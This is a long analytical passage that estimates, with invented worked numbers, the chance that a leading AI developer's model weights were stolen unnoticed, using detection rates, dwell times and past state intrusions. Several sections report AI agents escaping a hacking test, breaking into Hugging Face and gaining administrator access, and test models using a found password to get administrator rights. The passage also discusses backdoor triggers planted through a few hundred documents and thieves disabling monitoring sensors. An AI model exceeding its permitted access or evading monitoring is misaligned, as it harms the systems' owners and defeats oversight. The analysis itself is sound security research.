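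Lohn also gave reasons why China might not bother to steal American models. He argued that American companies are racing to build the most capable system at any cost, while China is trying to spread cheap models that are good enough for most uses. China's government blocks American AI services, and the US commerce secretary said that month that Chinese buyers had not purchased any of the American AI chips the US had recently allowed them to buy. The Chinese government worries about depending on foreign technology that may carry its makers' political views or hidden triggers, and a stolen American model would raise the same worries. Lohn cites research showing that as few as 250 planted documents can put such a trigger into a model.

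China also has other ways to acquire the technology. Lohn lists recruiting researchers, smuggling chips and training on the answers of American models. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused China of the last of these. He puts Chinese models about six months behind the American leaders. A government that is closing such a gap by easier means has less to gain from a risky theft, but its use of these methods also makes it hard to believe that scruples would hold it back.

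Lohn concludes that the incentives are "mixed" and gives no probability, but his account suggests that an attempt was less likely in 2024 than in 2026. As an invented example, if the chance that some state made a serious attempt was 10% in the first year, 15% in the second and 35% in the third, the chance of at least one attempt over the three years would be just over 50%.

Rival companies have a commercial motive to steal weights, and the argument about them has been more heated. Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, pointed out that Google, Amazon and Microsoft host Anthropic's models in their data centres while also building or selling AI of their own. He guessed there was a 6% chance that, within the next year, at least one of the three would think it worth the risk to try to steal a competitor's weights. At the same annual rate, the chance over three years would be about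 17%.

He defended the guess with a hypothetical company. Its share price depends 30% on having the best model, stealing weights could make that outcome 10% more likely, and the chance of being caught is 10%. The theft is then worth 3% of the company's value, and is profitable as long as getting caught would cost less than 30%. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that the theft would be a felony, with prison for executives and permanent damage to the company, and put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at roughly zero. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests with less to gain.

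Hodak's point about prison is strong, and Habryka agreed that such a theft was unlikely. But his rough calculation shows that the chance of an attempt depends on the chance of being caught. If the chance of being caught were 2%, the same theft would be profitable unless discovery wiped out more than the company's entire value. A developer that watches its weights closely therefore raises its notice rate and also lowers p, at least for thieves with a reputation to lose.

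Criminals can sell what they take or demand money for keeping it private. Some might want a model with its safety training removed, and an old model may be enough for that. Nevo says that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it hardly matters to him that the developer has a better one a few months later. But running a stolen model takes expensive hardware, and passwords are easier to sell. The intruders at Fireworks, the hosting company, seem to have wanted access tokens for resale.

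### What developers say they can stop

A developer's own statements are useful evidence about the second factor, since a company has little reason to understate its security. In 2025 Anthropic introduced protections called the ASL-3 standards, partly to prevent the theft of model weights, and its policy is unusually specific about which attackers they were meant to stop. Habryka quotes the list: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Those groups make up roughly the first three RAND tiers.

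The policy's scope excluded state programmes "that specifically target us", about ten other groups with the resources of a state, and insiders who work for a government or can get onto the systems that process the weights. Anthropic has since replaced this version, so the list describes its aims in 2025, not its defences in late 2026.

The company might have stopped some state operations even though they were out of scope. Its stated reason for leaving those attackers out was that the models of the time would not add much to their ability to do harm, which has no bearing on whether they would try to steal the weights. For states, then, the policy means only that the company's assurance can't justify assuming a very low chance of success. For criminals, the policy gives some reason to assume a low chance, though that reason depends on the company's own assurance.

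Insiders are harder to define, as Habryka's dispute with Anthropic shows. He argued that cloud providers' staff can reach the machines that run Claude and that the policy did not exclude them. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied that he read "insiders" to include such people. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, said the company applied the same standard in its cloud partners' data centres as everywhere else. By Habryka's count, the wider definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and thought it would be quite difficult for someone who could only log in to the same machines to extract the weights.

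The number of people matters a great deal. If each person had a 1-in-20,000 chance (an invented figure) of trying to take the weights and succeeding over three years, the chance of theft would be 0.5% with 100 people and about 14% with 3,000. Under Karnofsky's distinction, the 14% would be lower, because most of the 3,000 would have a much smaller chance than an engineer with authorised access.

The newest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it had delayed the first stage of training a new flagship model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of weights and other intellectual property. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de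 su IA* reports that the company may stop work again if it judges its security inadequate for new capabilities.

Anthropic's filing also describes threats from government-backed hackers, job applicants with false identities and employees under outside pressure, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This list is almost worthless as evidence that any of these things have happened. Companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they sell shares, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, and Anthropic's lawyers would have included these threats whether or not they had occurred.

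The delay is better evidence, because the company lost time in a race. It means that, at some point before the new training run, Anthropic thought its security was not good enough for the model it was about to build. The same security protected the older models, which is a reason to worry about them, though the company may have thought it sufficient for those models and wanted more for a more valuable one. The company did act, and the weights should now be harder to steal. That is a reason to lower the chance that a theft attempt succeeds from late 2026 onwards, but not before the work was done.

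### What states have stolen before

Another way to estimate p is to look at how often similar companies have lost similar things. The closest match is source code, the human-readable text of a program, which is also secret, valuable and easy to copy without leaving a gap. States have taken it, or got into the places where companies keep it, several times:

- Google announced in January 2010 that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and had targeted at least twenty other large companies. Lohn counts this campaign, known as Operation Aurora, among China's major thefts from American technology companies.
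- Microsoft said in February 2021 that the SolarWinds intruders had downloaded some of the source code for its cloud and email products. In March 2024 it reported that the same Russian group had got into some of its code repositories again.
- F5, which makes network equipment, disclosed in October 2025 that hackers working for a state had taken part of the source code of its main product.

In a comparable case involving an insider, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres by uploading more than 500 files to a personal account over about a year. The files did not include model weights.

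These cases show that states try to steal from large technology companies and sometimes succeed against firms with big security teams. They don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many companies the same states attacked without success. Weights may also be easier to protect than source code, because thousands of engineers may need to read source code every day, whereas a company can keep its weights on a few servers and watch for very large transfers. However, Nevo calls the software and hardware used for machine learning "shockingly insecure" compared with other infrastructure, and says that some widely used tools come with a warning that they are not meant for secure settings.

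The known cases are also a minimum, because a theft can be counted only after someone discovers and announces it. Even then, it may stay unclear what was stolen. The SolarWinds intruders had about 14 months of undetected access, and Nevo says outsiders still don't know everything they took, partly because governments classify their losses and companies play theirs down.

Suppose 10% of comparable companies have had a known theft in a three-year period, and only half of all thefts become known. (Both figures are invented.) The real rate is then 10% divided by 50%, or 20%, and silence at a particular company lowers the probability of a theft there to 11.1%. An observer who uses the known rate of 10% as p gets 5.3% instead. This also uses the record twice, but the error is easier to miss because the observer has used the record of source-code thefts instead of weight thefts. That record already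 omits the half of thefts that stayed hidden, and the rule for silence then removes half of what remains.

Dividing by visibility requires knowing what share of source-code thefts come to light, which is no easier to measure than the share for weights. If that share were 25%, the same 10% rate of known thefts would imply a real rate of 40%.

### Forecasts and confident claims

The best known forecast of weight theft is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading American company's security is at RAND's level 2 in early 2026. The company is working towards level 3 but is still far from being able to protect against states. China steals the weights of its best model in February 2027, with spies copying them in pieces from many servers at once.

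Readers can check this reasoning step by step, and someone who thinks the company would have reached level 4 by then can revise that step and see how the conclusion changes. But it is only one scenario, and each added detail makes a scenario less probable, even though detailed stories often feel more probable than vague ones. The scenario's date has not arrived, so it has not been tested. The company in it also notices the theft almost at once, so it is a forecast of a detected theft, not a hidden one. Prediction markets on whether a theft will be announced have a similar limit, because they estimate p and the chance of an announcement together.

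Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of AI, says he is "90% sure" that there are spies in the AI laboratories. The State of AI reports that he had joined only earlier that year, so he had only months to see any evidence. A researcher also wouldn't normally learn what a company's security staff know about suspected spies.

How much Coxon's claim should move an observer depends on how much more likely he would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Someone who resigns in alarm, and who knows that governments spy on valuable companies, might say the same thing without having seen any suspicious colleagues. To use invented figures, if an observer already thought it 60% likely that the laboratories had spies in them, and believed Coxon was 1.5 times as likely to say so if they did as if they didn't, the probability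 would rise to 69%, well short of his 90%. If he showed evidence, such as a colleague caught copying files, it could move the observer much further, and his own percentage would no longer matter.

Even a proven spy might be after something other than the weights, such as training methods, research plans or the names of people worth recruiting, and a spy without access to the weights would need help to take them. Coxon's claim is therefore a reason to raise the estimated chance of a serious attempt by a state, and a weaker reason to raise the chance that such an attempt succeeds.

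Habryka's 6% has the same weakness, since he offered no cases to support it. He did specify that it covered three companies over one year and explain what would raise or lower it, so others can say exactly where they disagree. That makes it a more useful input than a higher estimate for an undefined event, though no more likely to be right.

### The example's starting probabilities

The worked example concerns one leading developer over three years and three kinds of thief. Every number in the table is invented.

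| Kind of thief | Chance of a serious attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Insiders and rival firms | 0.25 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Criminals | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Total | | | 20% |

The evidence supports these numbers only roughly. An even chance that some state tried, most likely in the last year, fits the mixed motives Lohn describes. The 20% chance of success could be too low, since Anthropic's 2025 policy did not promise protection against targeted state operations, or too high if several terabytes would be hard to move out unnoticed or most operations fail for mundane reasons. The 25% for insiders and rivals is somewhat above the 17% that follows from Habryka's guess, because it also includes employees who act for themselves. Criminals get a high chance of trying because there are so many of them, and the lowest chance of success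 because developers design their defences with them in mind.

Adding the three rows to get 20% assumes that at most one kind of thief took the weights, although a state and a criminal gang could both have succeeded. If the three thefts were independent, the chance of at least one would be 18.8%. The example uses 20% because separate shares are easier to follow when silence affects each kind of thief differently, and an error of about one percentage point is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

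The table also leaves out the possibility that an AI model copies its own weights to an outside machine. Anthropic reported in its filing that four of its models had got into outside computer systems during tests that were wrongly connected to the internet, and that one of them used a password it found to gain administrator access. The company found no evidence that the models were trying to escape human oversight. An observer who takes the possibility of self-copying seriously can add a fourth row for it.

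The row for states has the most influence on the total. If a state has a 90% chance of trying and a 50% chance of succeeding, that row contributes 45% and the total is 55%. If those chances are 20% and 5%, the row contributes 1% and the total is 11%. Informed people could defend either pair of estimates, and the public evidence about motives and defences is too thin to choose between them.

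## Estimating the chance that the developer would notice

The worked example starts from a 20% chance of theft, with half of that assigned to theft by states. How much silence should lower the 20% depends first on the notice rate d, the chance that the developer itself discovers a theft. A developer has little reason to publish this number and may not know it, but outsiders can estimate it from how detection works and how often it has failed, at AI companies and elsewhere.

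### From trace to discovery

The developer can discover a theft only from traces, such as a login at an odd hour or a large transfer to an unfamiliar address. A trace leads to discovery if some system records it, the company still has the record when somebody looks, somebody does look, and that person understands what it means. The notice rate is the product of the four chances:

d = recorded × kept × examined × read correctly

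Each chance is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps worked. For instance, the chance of examination is the share of surviving records that somebody looks at. McGrew's method for judging the silence of ancient writers multiplies probabilities in the same way.

Suppose a company records 90% of thefts and keeps 90% of those records long enough. Its analysts correctly read 90% of the records they see, but they only have time to look at 10%. (These numbers are invented.) The notice rate is then 7.3%. A perfect recording system would raise it only to 8.1%, while enough analysts to look at half of the records would raise it to 36%. The notice rate can never be higher than the smallest of the four chances, so excellent logs help very little if analysts look at almost none of them.

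Organisations have failed at every one of these steps. Recording failed at Anthropic from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which describes a risk report the company published in August. During that time, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the log of suspicious exchanges that could have revealed the problem.

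Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them afterwards with one of its models. Most of the conversations that the model flagged came from the company's own teams and planned tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. None of this involved weight files, but Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

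Records also have to survive until somebody needs them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a yearly review by a security firm that Google owns, gives 90 days as the standard time for keeping logs. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes suspected Chinese spies who used a hidden access tool called Brickstorm to stay inside American organisations for an average of 393 days. By the time anyone found them, the records of how they got in often no longer existed. In several cases the intruders had also removed the tool, and investigators found it only in old backups.

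Many of the devices involved were of a kind that security teams often don't monitor, or even list, so nobody was examining them.

The US Justice Department examined a trace of the SolarWinds intrusion in 2020 but didn't realise what it had found. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) relays reporting by *Wired* that in late May the department noticed unusual traffic between a server running a trial version of SolarWinds' software and an unfamiliar outside system. The traffic was the work of Russian intruders who had hidden a backdoor in the software, and their operation stayed secret for another six months.

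A theft normally leaves more than one trace. If the thief's login, the reading of the file and the transfer each had an independent 30% chance of exposing the theft, the chance that at least one did would be 66%. But a thief who takes over the central log system may be able to hide all three traces. If thieves manage that half the time, d falls to 33%.

### The chance of discovery each day

A thief who needs months gives the developer more opportunities to notice than a thief who needs a weekend. The simplest model assumes that the developer has the same chance q of discovering an intruder on every day of the operation. The intruder stays unnoticed for n days only by escaping discovery on each of them, so:

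chance of discovery within n days = 1 − (1−q)ⁿ

If the daily chance of discovery, q, is 1%, the developer catches 63% of thieves who need 100 days but only 3% of those who need three. To catch half of the three-day thieves, it would need a daily chance of about 21%. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a fixed daily chance of discovery, and concludes that attackers could cut the time needed to steal a model from months to days.

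Assuming a constant daily chance of discovery understates the chance of catching fast thieves. Someone who sends the same file in three days instead of 100 has to move about 33 times as much data each day. If the daily chance of discovery rose in proportion, to 33%, the developer would catch 70% of fast thieves, slightly more than its share of slow ones. Whether it would rise that much depends on what the developer monitors. A company that tracks the total volume of data leaving its servers is more likely to catch a fast thief than one that watches only for suspicious logins.

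The notice rate covers only completed thefts. If the security team discovers an intruder on day 40 of a 100-day operation, before a usable copy has left, no theft has happened. Such discoveries belong in the starting probability, because they lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. Most thieves who complete a theft have already escaped detection during the operation, so a developer whose alarms stop many thieves can still have a low notice rate for the ones who get through.

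After a quick theft, discovery depends mostly on somebody searching old records, and less on alarms that sound during the theft. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the developer keeps its logs for 90 days, and on each of those days there is a 0.1% chance that somebody finds the evidence. The chance of discovering the theft is then about 9%. Keeping the logs for a year would raise it to 31%. Searching them ten times as effectively, at 1% a day, would raise it to 60% even with the 90-day limit.

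### How long intruders stay

Security firms report dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery, which is close to a measure of the daily chance of discovery. In the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days both for spies and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

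The overall median is short partly because some criminals want their victims to know about the intrusion. Ransomware gangs lock a company's files or threaten to publish them, then demand money. In 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim first heard about the intrusion from the attackers. Someone who steals weights to use them has no such reason to contact the developer, so the figure for spies is a better guide.

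If the daily chance of discovery, q, is constant, a median discovery time of 14 days means q is about 4.8%, and a median of 122 days means q is about 0.57%. At 0.57%, a developer would catch 43% of thieves who need 100 days and 1.7% of those who need three.

Even these low figures are probably too high, because dwell time statistics leave out intruders who were never found. Suppose a company suffers ten intrusions and finds only five of them, after ten days each. Its average recorded dwell time is ten days. If it then buys better tools and finds the other five, which have been there for three years, the average rises to more than 500 days, even though the company has become better at finding intruders. Better detection may also explain part of the rise in Mandiant's median. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and North Korean workers, but its investigators may have seen more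 of these cases either because there were more or because victims had become better at noticing them.

Victims' own staff were the first to detect 52% of the intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43% a year earlier. Outsiders such as the police or a security company informed the victim in 34% of cases, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14%. These percentages cover only intrusions that somebody discovered, so the chance that a victim notices an intrusion is lower than 52% if some are never discovered. If 1,000 companies have an intruder and only 500 of the intrusions are ever discovered, the victims notice 52% of those 500, or 260, and the notice rate is 26%.

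Mandiant's figures also leave out some intrusions that were caught quickly. A company that spots an intruder within an hour and shuts them out may never hire an outside firm to investigate, so the case won't appear in the data. For ordinary criminals, this omission could roughly offset the missing intrusions that were never detected. That is unlikely for intelligence services, because they are much harder to find and a company that does find one has good reason to call in specialists.

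### Long intrusions by states

States have stayed hidden for much longer than Mandiant's medians in several well-documented operations, as the table shows.

| Operation | Time before discovery | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds (Russian foreign intelligence) | About 22 months, from January 2019 to November 2020 | FireEye, a security firm that was itself a victim |
| Volt Typhoon (Chinese state group), longest known cases | At least five years | US agencies helping the victims |
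| Volt Typhoon, at a Massachusetts utility | About nine months, from February to November 2023 | The FBI, which telephoned the utility |
| Brickstorm (suspected Chinese groups) | 393 days on average | Mandiant's investigators, and some victims that scanned their backups |

The SolarWinds dates come from *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. The 22 months run from the earliest known break-in at SolarWinds and are longer than the 14 months Nevo mentioned. According to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, SolarWinds learned of the backdoor in its software from one of the victims, FireEye, which had detected intruders in its own systems. The Washington Times (2021) quotes Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, as saying that before FireEye's announcement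 the campaign had gone undetected by "the multibillion-dollar U.S. government cybersecurity enterprise or anyone else".

FireEye did notice the intrusion, so it counts as a detection when estimating d. But FireEye sold intrusion detection and owned Mandiant at the time, so few companies were better placed to catch a foreign intelligence service. A leading AI developer can also afford good security staff, but finding spies is only part of their job.

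The hacking group Volt Typhoon has hidden inside American power, water, transport and communications networks. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, reports signs that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months* describes a smaller victim, the electricity and water department of Littleton, Massachusetts, whose assistant general manager learned of the intrusion from an FBI call.

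These cases need some adjustment before they apply to weight theft. Volt Typhoon aims to remain in place in case of a conflict, so it has a reason to stay for years, whereas a weight thief could leave once the copy was complete. CISA also notes that some of the victims were small organisations with limited security. A leading AI developer should be better than a town utility at noticing an intruder who stays for nine months. However, the thief may need only a few days, and having much less time to notice could easily cancel out the developer's advantage in skill.

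The count of victims is also incomplete. US officials told reporters that any figure they gave for Volt Typhoon was "likely an underestimate", according to The Record. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expected companies to keep finding traces of Brickstorm for at least two more years. The 393-day average covers only the victims known by September 2025. An intrusion that was already under way then but was discovered a year later would have lasted longer than most of those intrusions.

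### Test intrusions

A developer can hire a team to try to copy a dummy file and count how often its staff catch the attempts, so it doesn't have to rely on evidence from other organisations' failures. Mandiant recommends realistic tests of this kind and advises companies to measure how long their staff take to detect and respond to them.

Suppose a developer runs ten tests and its staff catch four (an invented result). The simple estimate of d is 40%, but ten tests are too few to trust it completely. A common method starts by treating every value of d from 0% to 100% as equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. Bayes' rule then gives each value more or less weight according to how well it predicts four catches in ten. The average of the weighted values is:

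(4 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.42

There is a 95% chance that the true value of d lies between about 17% and 69%. With 40 catches in 100 tests, the average would be almost the same, but the range would narrow to about 31% to 50%. The average is enough to calculate how silence changes the probability of one possible theft, because the chance of missing that theft is one minus the average of d. The width of the range matters to a company deciding whether to run more tests.

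The method also avoids overconfident estimates of 0% or 100%. A company whose staff caught the team in all ten tests would get an estimate of 92%, and one whose staff never caught it would get 8%.

The larger problem is that the result applies only to thieves who behave like the hired team. A testing team usually has weeks and a limited budget, and it must not break the law or damage the company's systems. A state can spend years preparing, use software flaws nobody else knows about, and recruit or threaten an employee. It can also wait for a week when the security team is busy. The 42% estimate from tests is therefore a poor guide to the chance of detecting an attacker in the top two of RAND's five tiers. If a state would avoid detection in nine out of ten cases where the hired team was caught, d for states would be about 4%, but no test can measure that nine-in-ten figure.

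Tests can also make d look too low. To save time, the company may give the team things that an ordinary criminal would have to obtain alone, such as the layout of the network or a working employee account. Staff who know that tests happen might watch more closely than usual, although they might mistake a real intruder for a test.

### What turns up when scrutiny rises

Another way to estimate d is to compare what people found before and after they suddenly began looking much harder. Economists have used this method on corporate fraud, which also goes unreported when it succeeds.

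In 2002 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, and those companies' accounts received unusual attention. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2024), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, compared the frauds that came to light at Andersen's former clients with those that came to light at other companies. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among the former clients, then:

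share of fraud detected in normal times = rate of exposed fraud at ordinary companies / rate of exposed fraud at closely examined companies

For example, if fraud came to light at 3% of ordinary companies and 9% of closely examined ones (invented figures), ordinary scrutiny would be catching one fraud in three. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated roughly the same share from real data. They described the hidden share as a minimum, because the extra scrutiny presumably missed some frauds too. But their estimate of the hidden share would be too high if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies to begin with.

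The one-third figure doesn't apply to weight theft. Companies must keep accounts for years, and auditors must read them, but a company may delete its network logs after three months without anyone having looked at them. The method still applies, and the SolarWinds campaign gives a rough version of it. After FireEye announced its discovery, CISA ordered federal agencies to check whether they had been affected, and other customers searched too. GAO reports that the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies, and that SolarWinds put the total at fewer than 100 customers, about half the number Nevo gave.

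If FireEye was the only one of about 100 victims that recognised the intruders without help, about 1% of victims noticed. If four others also did so without announcing it, the rate was 5%. The true rate would be lower if the search that followed missed some victims. It may have, since agencies had preserved their data to varying degrees and GAO warned that the intruders might still have undiscovered access.

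This is still weak evidence about an AI developer. The same intruders used the same backdoor in every case, so the victims are closer to one case than to 100 independent ones. The intruders also tried to avoid attention at every victim. A company that guarded its most valuable files especially closely might have noticed the intrusion even though most of the victims did not.

An AI developer could apply the method to itself by paying outsiders to search a year of old records. If the search found eight intrusions, including two that routine monitoring had already caught, then monitoring had caught at most a quarter of that year's intrusions. The search would mostly find ordinary intrusions rather than weight thefts, and only where records survived, but it would give the company a measured limit on how much its monitoring catches, which it may not have now.

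### What AI developers missed in 2026

Three incidents in 2026 involved leading AI developers' own ability to notice misuse of their systems. None of them was a theft of weights.

In April, Anthropic received an outside tip about people using its models without permission. It confirmed that a few contractors at firms that label training data had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, according to The Next Web. They used the key for purposes outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of the tip.

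This counts as a miss for d, because the information came from outside Anthropic. The company responded impressively fast, but only after somebody told it. The contractors could send requests to the models but could not copy them, and Anthropic said that nobody took weights or entered its core networks. It may monitor its weight files more carefully than it monitors the use of keys. Even so, the contractors were using the company's most closely guarded product, and nothing suggests they had the skills of an intelligence service.

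The October break-in at Anthropic is harder to interpret. A startup called Cathedral entered the company's business systems and emphasized how quickly it had done so, in 12 hours according to Infobae's headline. Anthropic stressed that nobody had reached the weights. Neither account shows whether Anthropic's staff would have discovered the break-in without being told.

That point determines how strong the evidence is from Anthropic having seen no sign of anyone else using the same flaws. If the staff spotted Cathedral early, they would probably have spotted others who came the same way, so the lack of any sign is good evidence that there were none. If the staff learned of the break-in from the intruders, they could also have missed an earlier, quieter visitor. The statement about weights may rest on separate, better records, since a company can monitor a few storage servers more closely than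 the software its sales staff use.

OpenAI had the most complete set of warnings. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July turned out to be its own, and had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the technical report that OpenAI published in August. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that they did not need to stop the test. A month earlier, another OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission.

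So OpenAI's systems recorded the activity, and its staff examined the records and worked out the cause, but they misjudged how serious the activity was. The company acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Staff who know that a test is running can attribute strange behaviour to it, which might help a thief who worked during the test.

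On 19 July the agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. An intruder with those credentials might be able to stop the sensors from reporting. Sabin's account does not suggest that the agents did this. They were trying to complete their test, whereas a thief with the same access would have had a strong reason to stop the sensors.

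Three incidents are far too few to calculate a notice rate, and they are not a fair sample. An intrusion that staff catch in the first hour may never reach the press, while failures lead to investigations and long reports. The incidents also come from business software, contractor accounts and test environments, which are all harder to guard than a small number of weight servers. Both companies have since changed their security. Anthropic, for instance, delayed training a new model to strengthen its protection against theft.

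Still, these two cases make it hard to defend a near 100% chance that a developer would notice any kind of thief. The contractors had no special resources, and OpenAI's staff had a correct alert two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anyone who assumed that a leading developer would notice nine out of ten intrusions of any kind should lower that figure.

### The example's notice rates

The table gives the worked example's notice rate for each kind of thief. Each rate is the product of the probabilities of the four steps, rounded. All the numbers are invented.

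| Kind of thief | Recorded | Kept | Examined | Read correctly | Notice rate (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Insiders and rival firms | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| States | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The rate for criminals is close to the 52% of intrusions that victims detected themselves in Mandiant's cases. That percentage is too high for companies in general because it leaves out intrusions nobody found, but a leading AI developer should be better than the average company at detecting criminals. The four chances in the criminals' row are each fairly high, but their product is only about one half.

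Insiders use accounts that the company gave them, so its systems are very likely to record what they do. The company is less likely to interpret those records correctly, because theft can look like normal work. The long stays of North Korean IT workers suggest that 0.5 could be too high for this chance, as does the case of a Google engineer who, according to prosecutors, uploaded files for about a year. A rival firm that hosts the developer's models in its own data centres would be even harder to catch, because it might control some of the records. But few insiders can reach the weights, and the company can examine everything they do.

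The table assumes that a state thief often avoids systems that keep records, deletes some of the remaining records or waits until they expire, and looks like an ordinary administrator to anyone who checks. The resulting estimate of 0.05 matches the more generous reading of the SolarWinds campaign. It is also close to the 4% we would get if a state avoided nine in ten of the detections in the invented tests.

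Someone who thinks that developers guard their weights much better than SolarWinds' customers guarded their email could reasonably put the chance of noticing a theft by a state at 0.15 or 0.2. This makes little difference, because finding nothing multiplies the odds of a state theft against no theft by 0.95 if the chance is 0.05, and by 0.85 if it is 0.15. To halve those odds, a company would have to be able to notice half of all thefts by intelligence services, and the record of the past few years gives little reason to think that any company can.

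## Estimating the chance that the thief would give itself away

The thief's conduct or a third party can still reveal a theft that the developer misses. The chance that this has happened by now, the outside exposure r, depends mostly on why the thief wanted the weights. A thief who posts them online exposes the theft at once, while one who uses them on private servers may never expose it.

An observer can estimate r for a group of thieves by listing their possible purposes, multiplying the share of thefts with each purpose by the chance that such a theft would be exposed, and adding up the results. For example, if half of a group would publish the weights, which is assumed to always expose the theft, and the other half would use them privately and give themselves away 10% of the time, r is 55%.

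Only public exposure counts towards r here. If a thief privately demands money, the developer learns of the theft, but the public learns of it only if the thief carries out the threat or the developer discloses the theft.

### Criminals who extort, sell or publish

Criminals often have to reveal a theft to profit from it. An extortionist must convince the developer that the copy is real and that refusing to pay will have consequences, which is why many ransomware gangs run public websites naming victims who refuse. The theft stays secret only if the developer pays. Paying achieves little, because the gang could keep its copy, but some companies might still pay to avoid the publicity.

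A thief could hide a sale to a single government more easily than one advertised on a criminal forum, where the thief has to expect police and security firms to be reading. After a sale to a government, the copy is about as well hidden as if the government had stolen it. In the short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that a government might pay more than $100 million for a leading model, but doubts that the weights are worth that much while open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

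Some thieves might publish the weights because they believe everybody should have them. Banerjee considers it very unlikely that such hacktivists would manage to steal a leading model. If they did, the developer could easily confirm that the published file was its own. For example, it could train its model in advance to respond in a special way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any suspicious model.

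The October breaches at the hosting company Fireworks AI are the nearest real example. According to Greig, investigators blamed the first on a well-known criminal group motivated by money. Claims Journal reports that Fireworks didn't say who was behind the second. The public learned from the company's own notice, not from a sale or a leak, that intruders had reached unfinished models.

An intruder did make visible use of other stolen data. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the coding company Cursor said that an attacker had obtained an access key it had given to Fireworks, then used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension (an add-on). Cursor warned its customers on 30 October, ten days before Fireworks published its account of the breaches. Somebody therefore used the credentials within weeks, while the models have not appeared in public.

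The worked example covers only thieves who set out to take weights, and the Fireworks intruders apparently did not. Even so, their case is a reason not to set r close to 100% for criminals.

### Rivals and insiders

A rival company could offer the stolen model to its customers, which would give outsiders a chance to recognise it. Banerjee argues that this would be unprofitable, at least for a state such as Russia, because the seller would need enough chips to match the developer's prices. It might be profitable if the stolen model was better than anything on sale, but then the developer could release the model too and undercut the thief. The cost argument is weaker for a large cloud company, which has plenty of chips, but such a company also has more to lose if somebody recognises the model.

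A rival has more to gain from using the weights privately. Its engineers could study how the model is built, compare their own work with it, or train their next model on its answers. Customers would see a better product and credit the rival's engineers. The theft might come out years later, if an employee falls out with the rival or a court orders it to hand over its files.

Insiders vary more. An employee might publish the weights out of conviction, take them to a new employer or sell them to a government. Only the first is sure to become public. Insiders also make mistakes that professional spies avoid, such as boasting to friends, which is a reason to set their r somewhat higher than a state's.

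### States

A state that steals weights has strong reasons to keep the theft secret. Banerjee points out that exposure would damage its relations with the country it stole from, and that developers would tighten their security, which could cost the state its next chance. (Banerjee suspects that states would have many chances anyway, because security is hard.)

The state could keep the theft secret and still get most of the benefit. It could strip out the model's safety training and use the model for mass surveillance, weapons development, or speeding up its own AI research. In Banerjee's hypothetical case, a developer has an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster, and a country that steals it can catch up far more easily. Outsiders would find an unreleased model's work especially hard to recognise, because they would never have used the model.

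The thefts with the worst consequences may therefore also be the hardest to detect. A state that quietly runs an unreleased model causes no public scandal, unlike a hacktivist who posts last year's model online.

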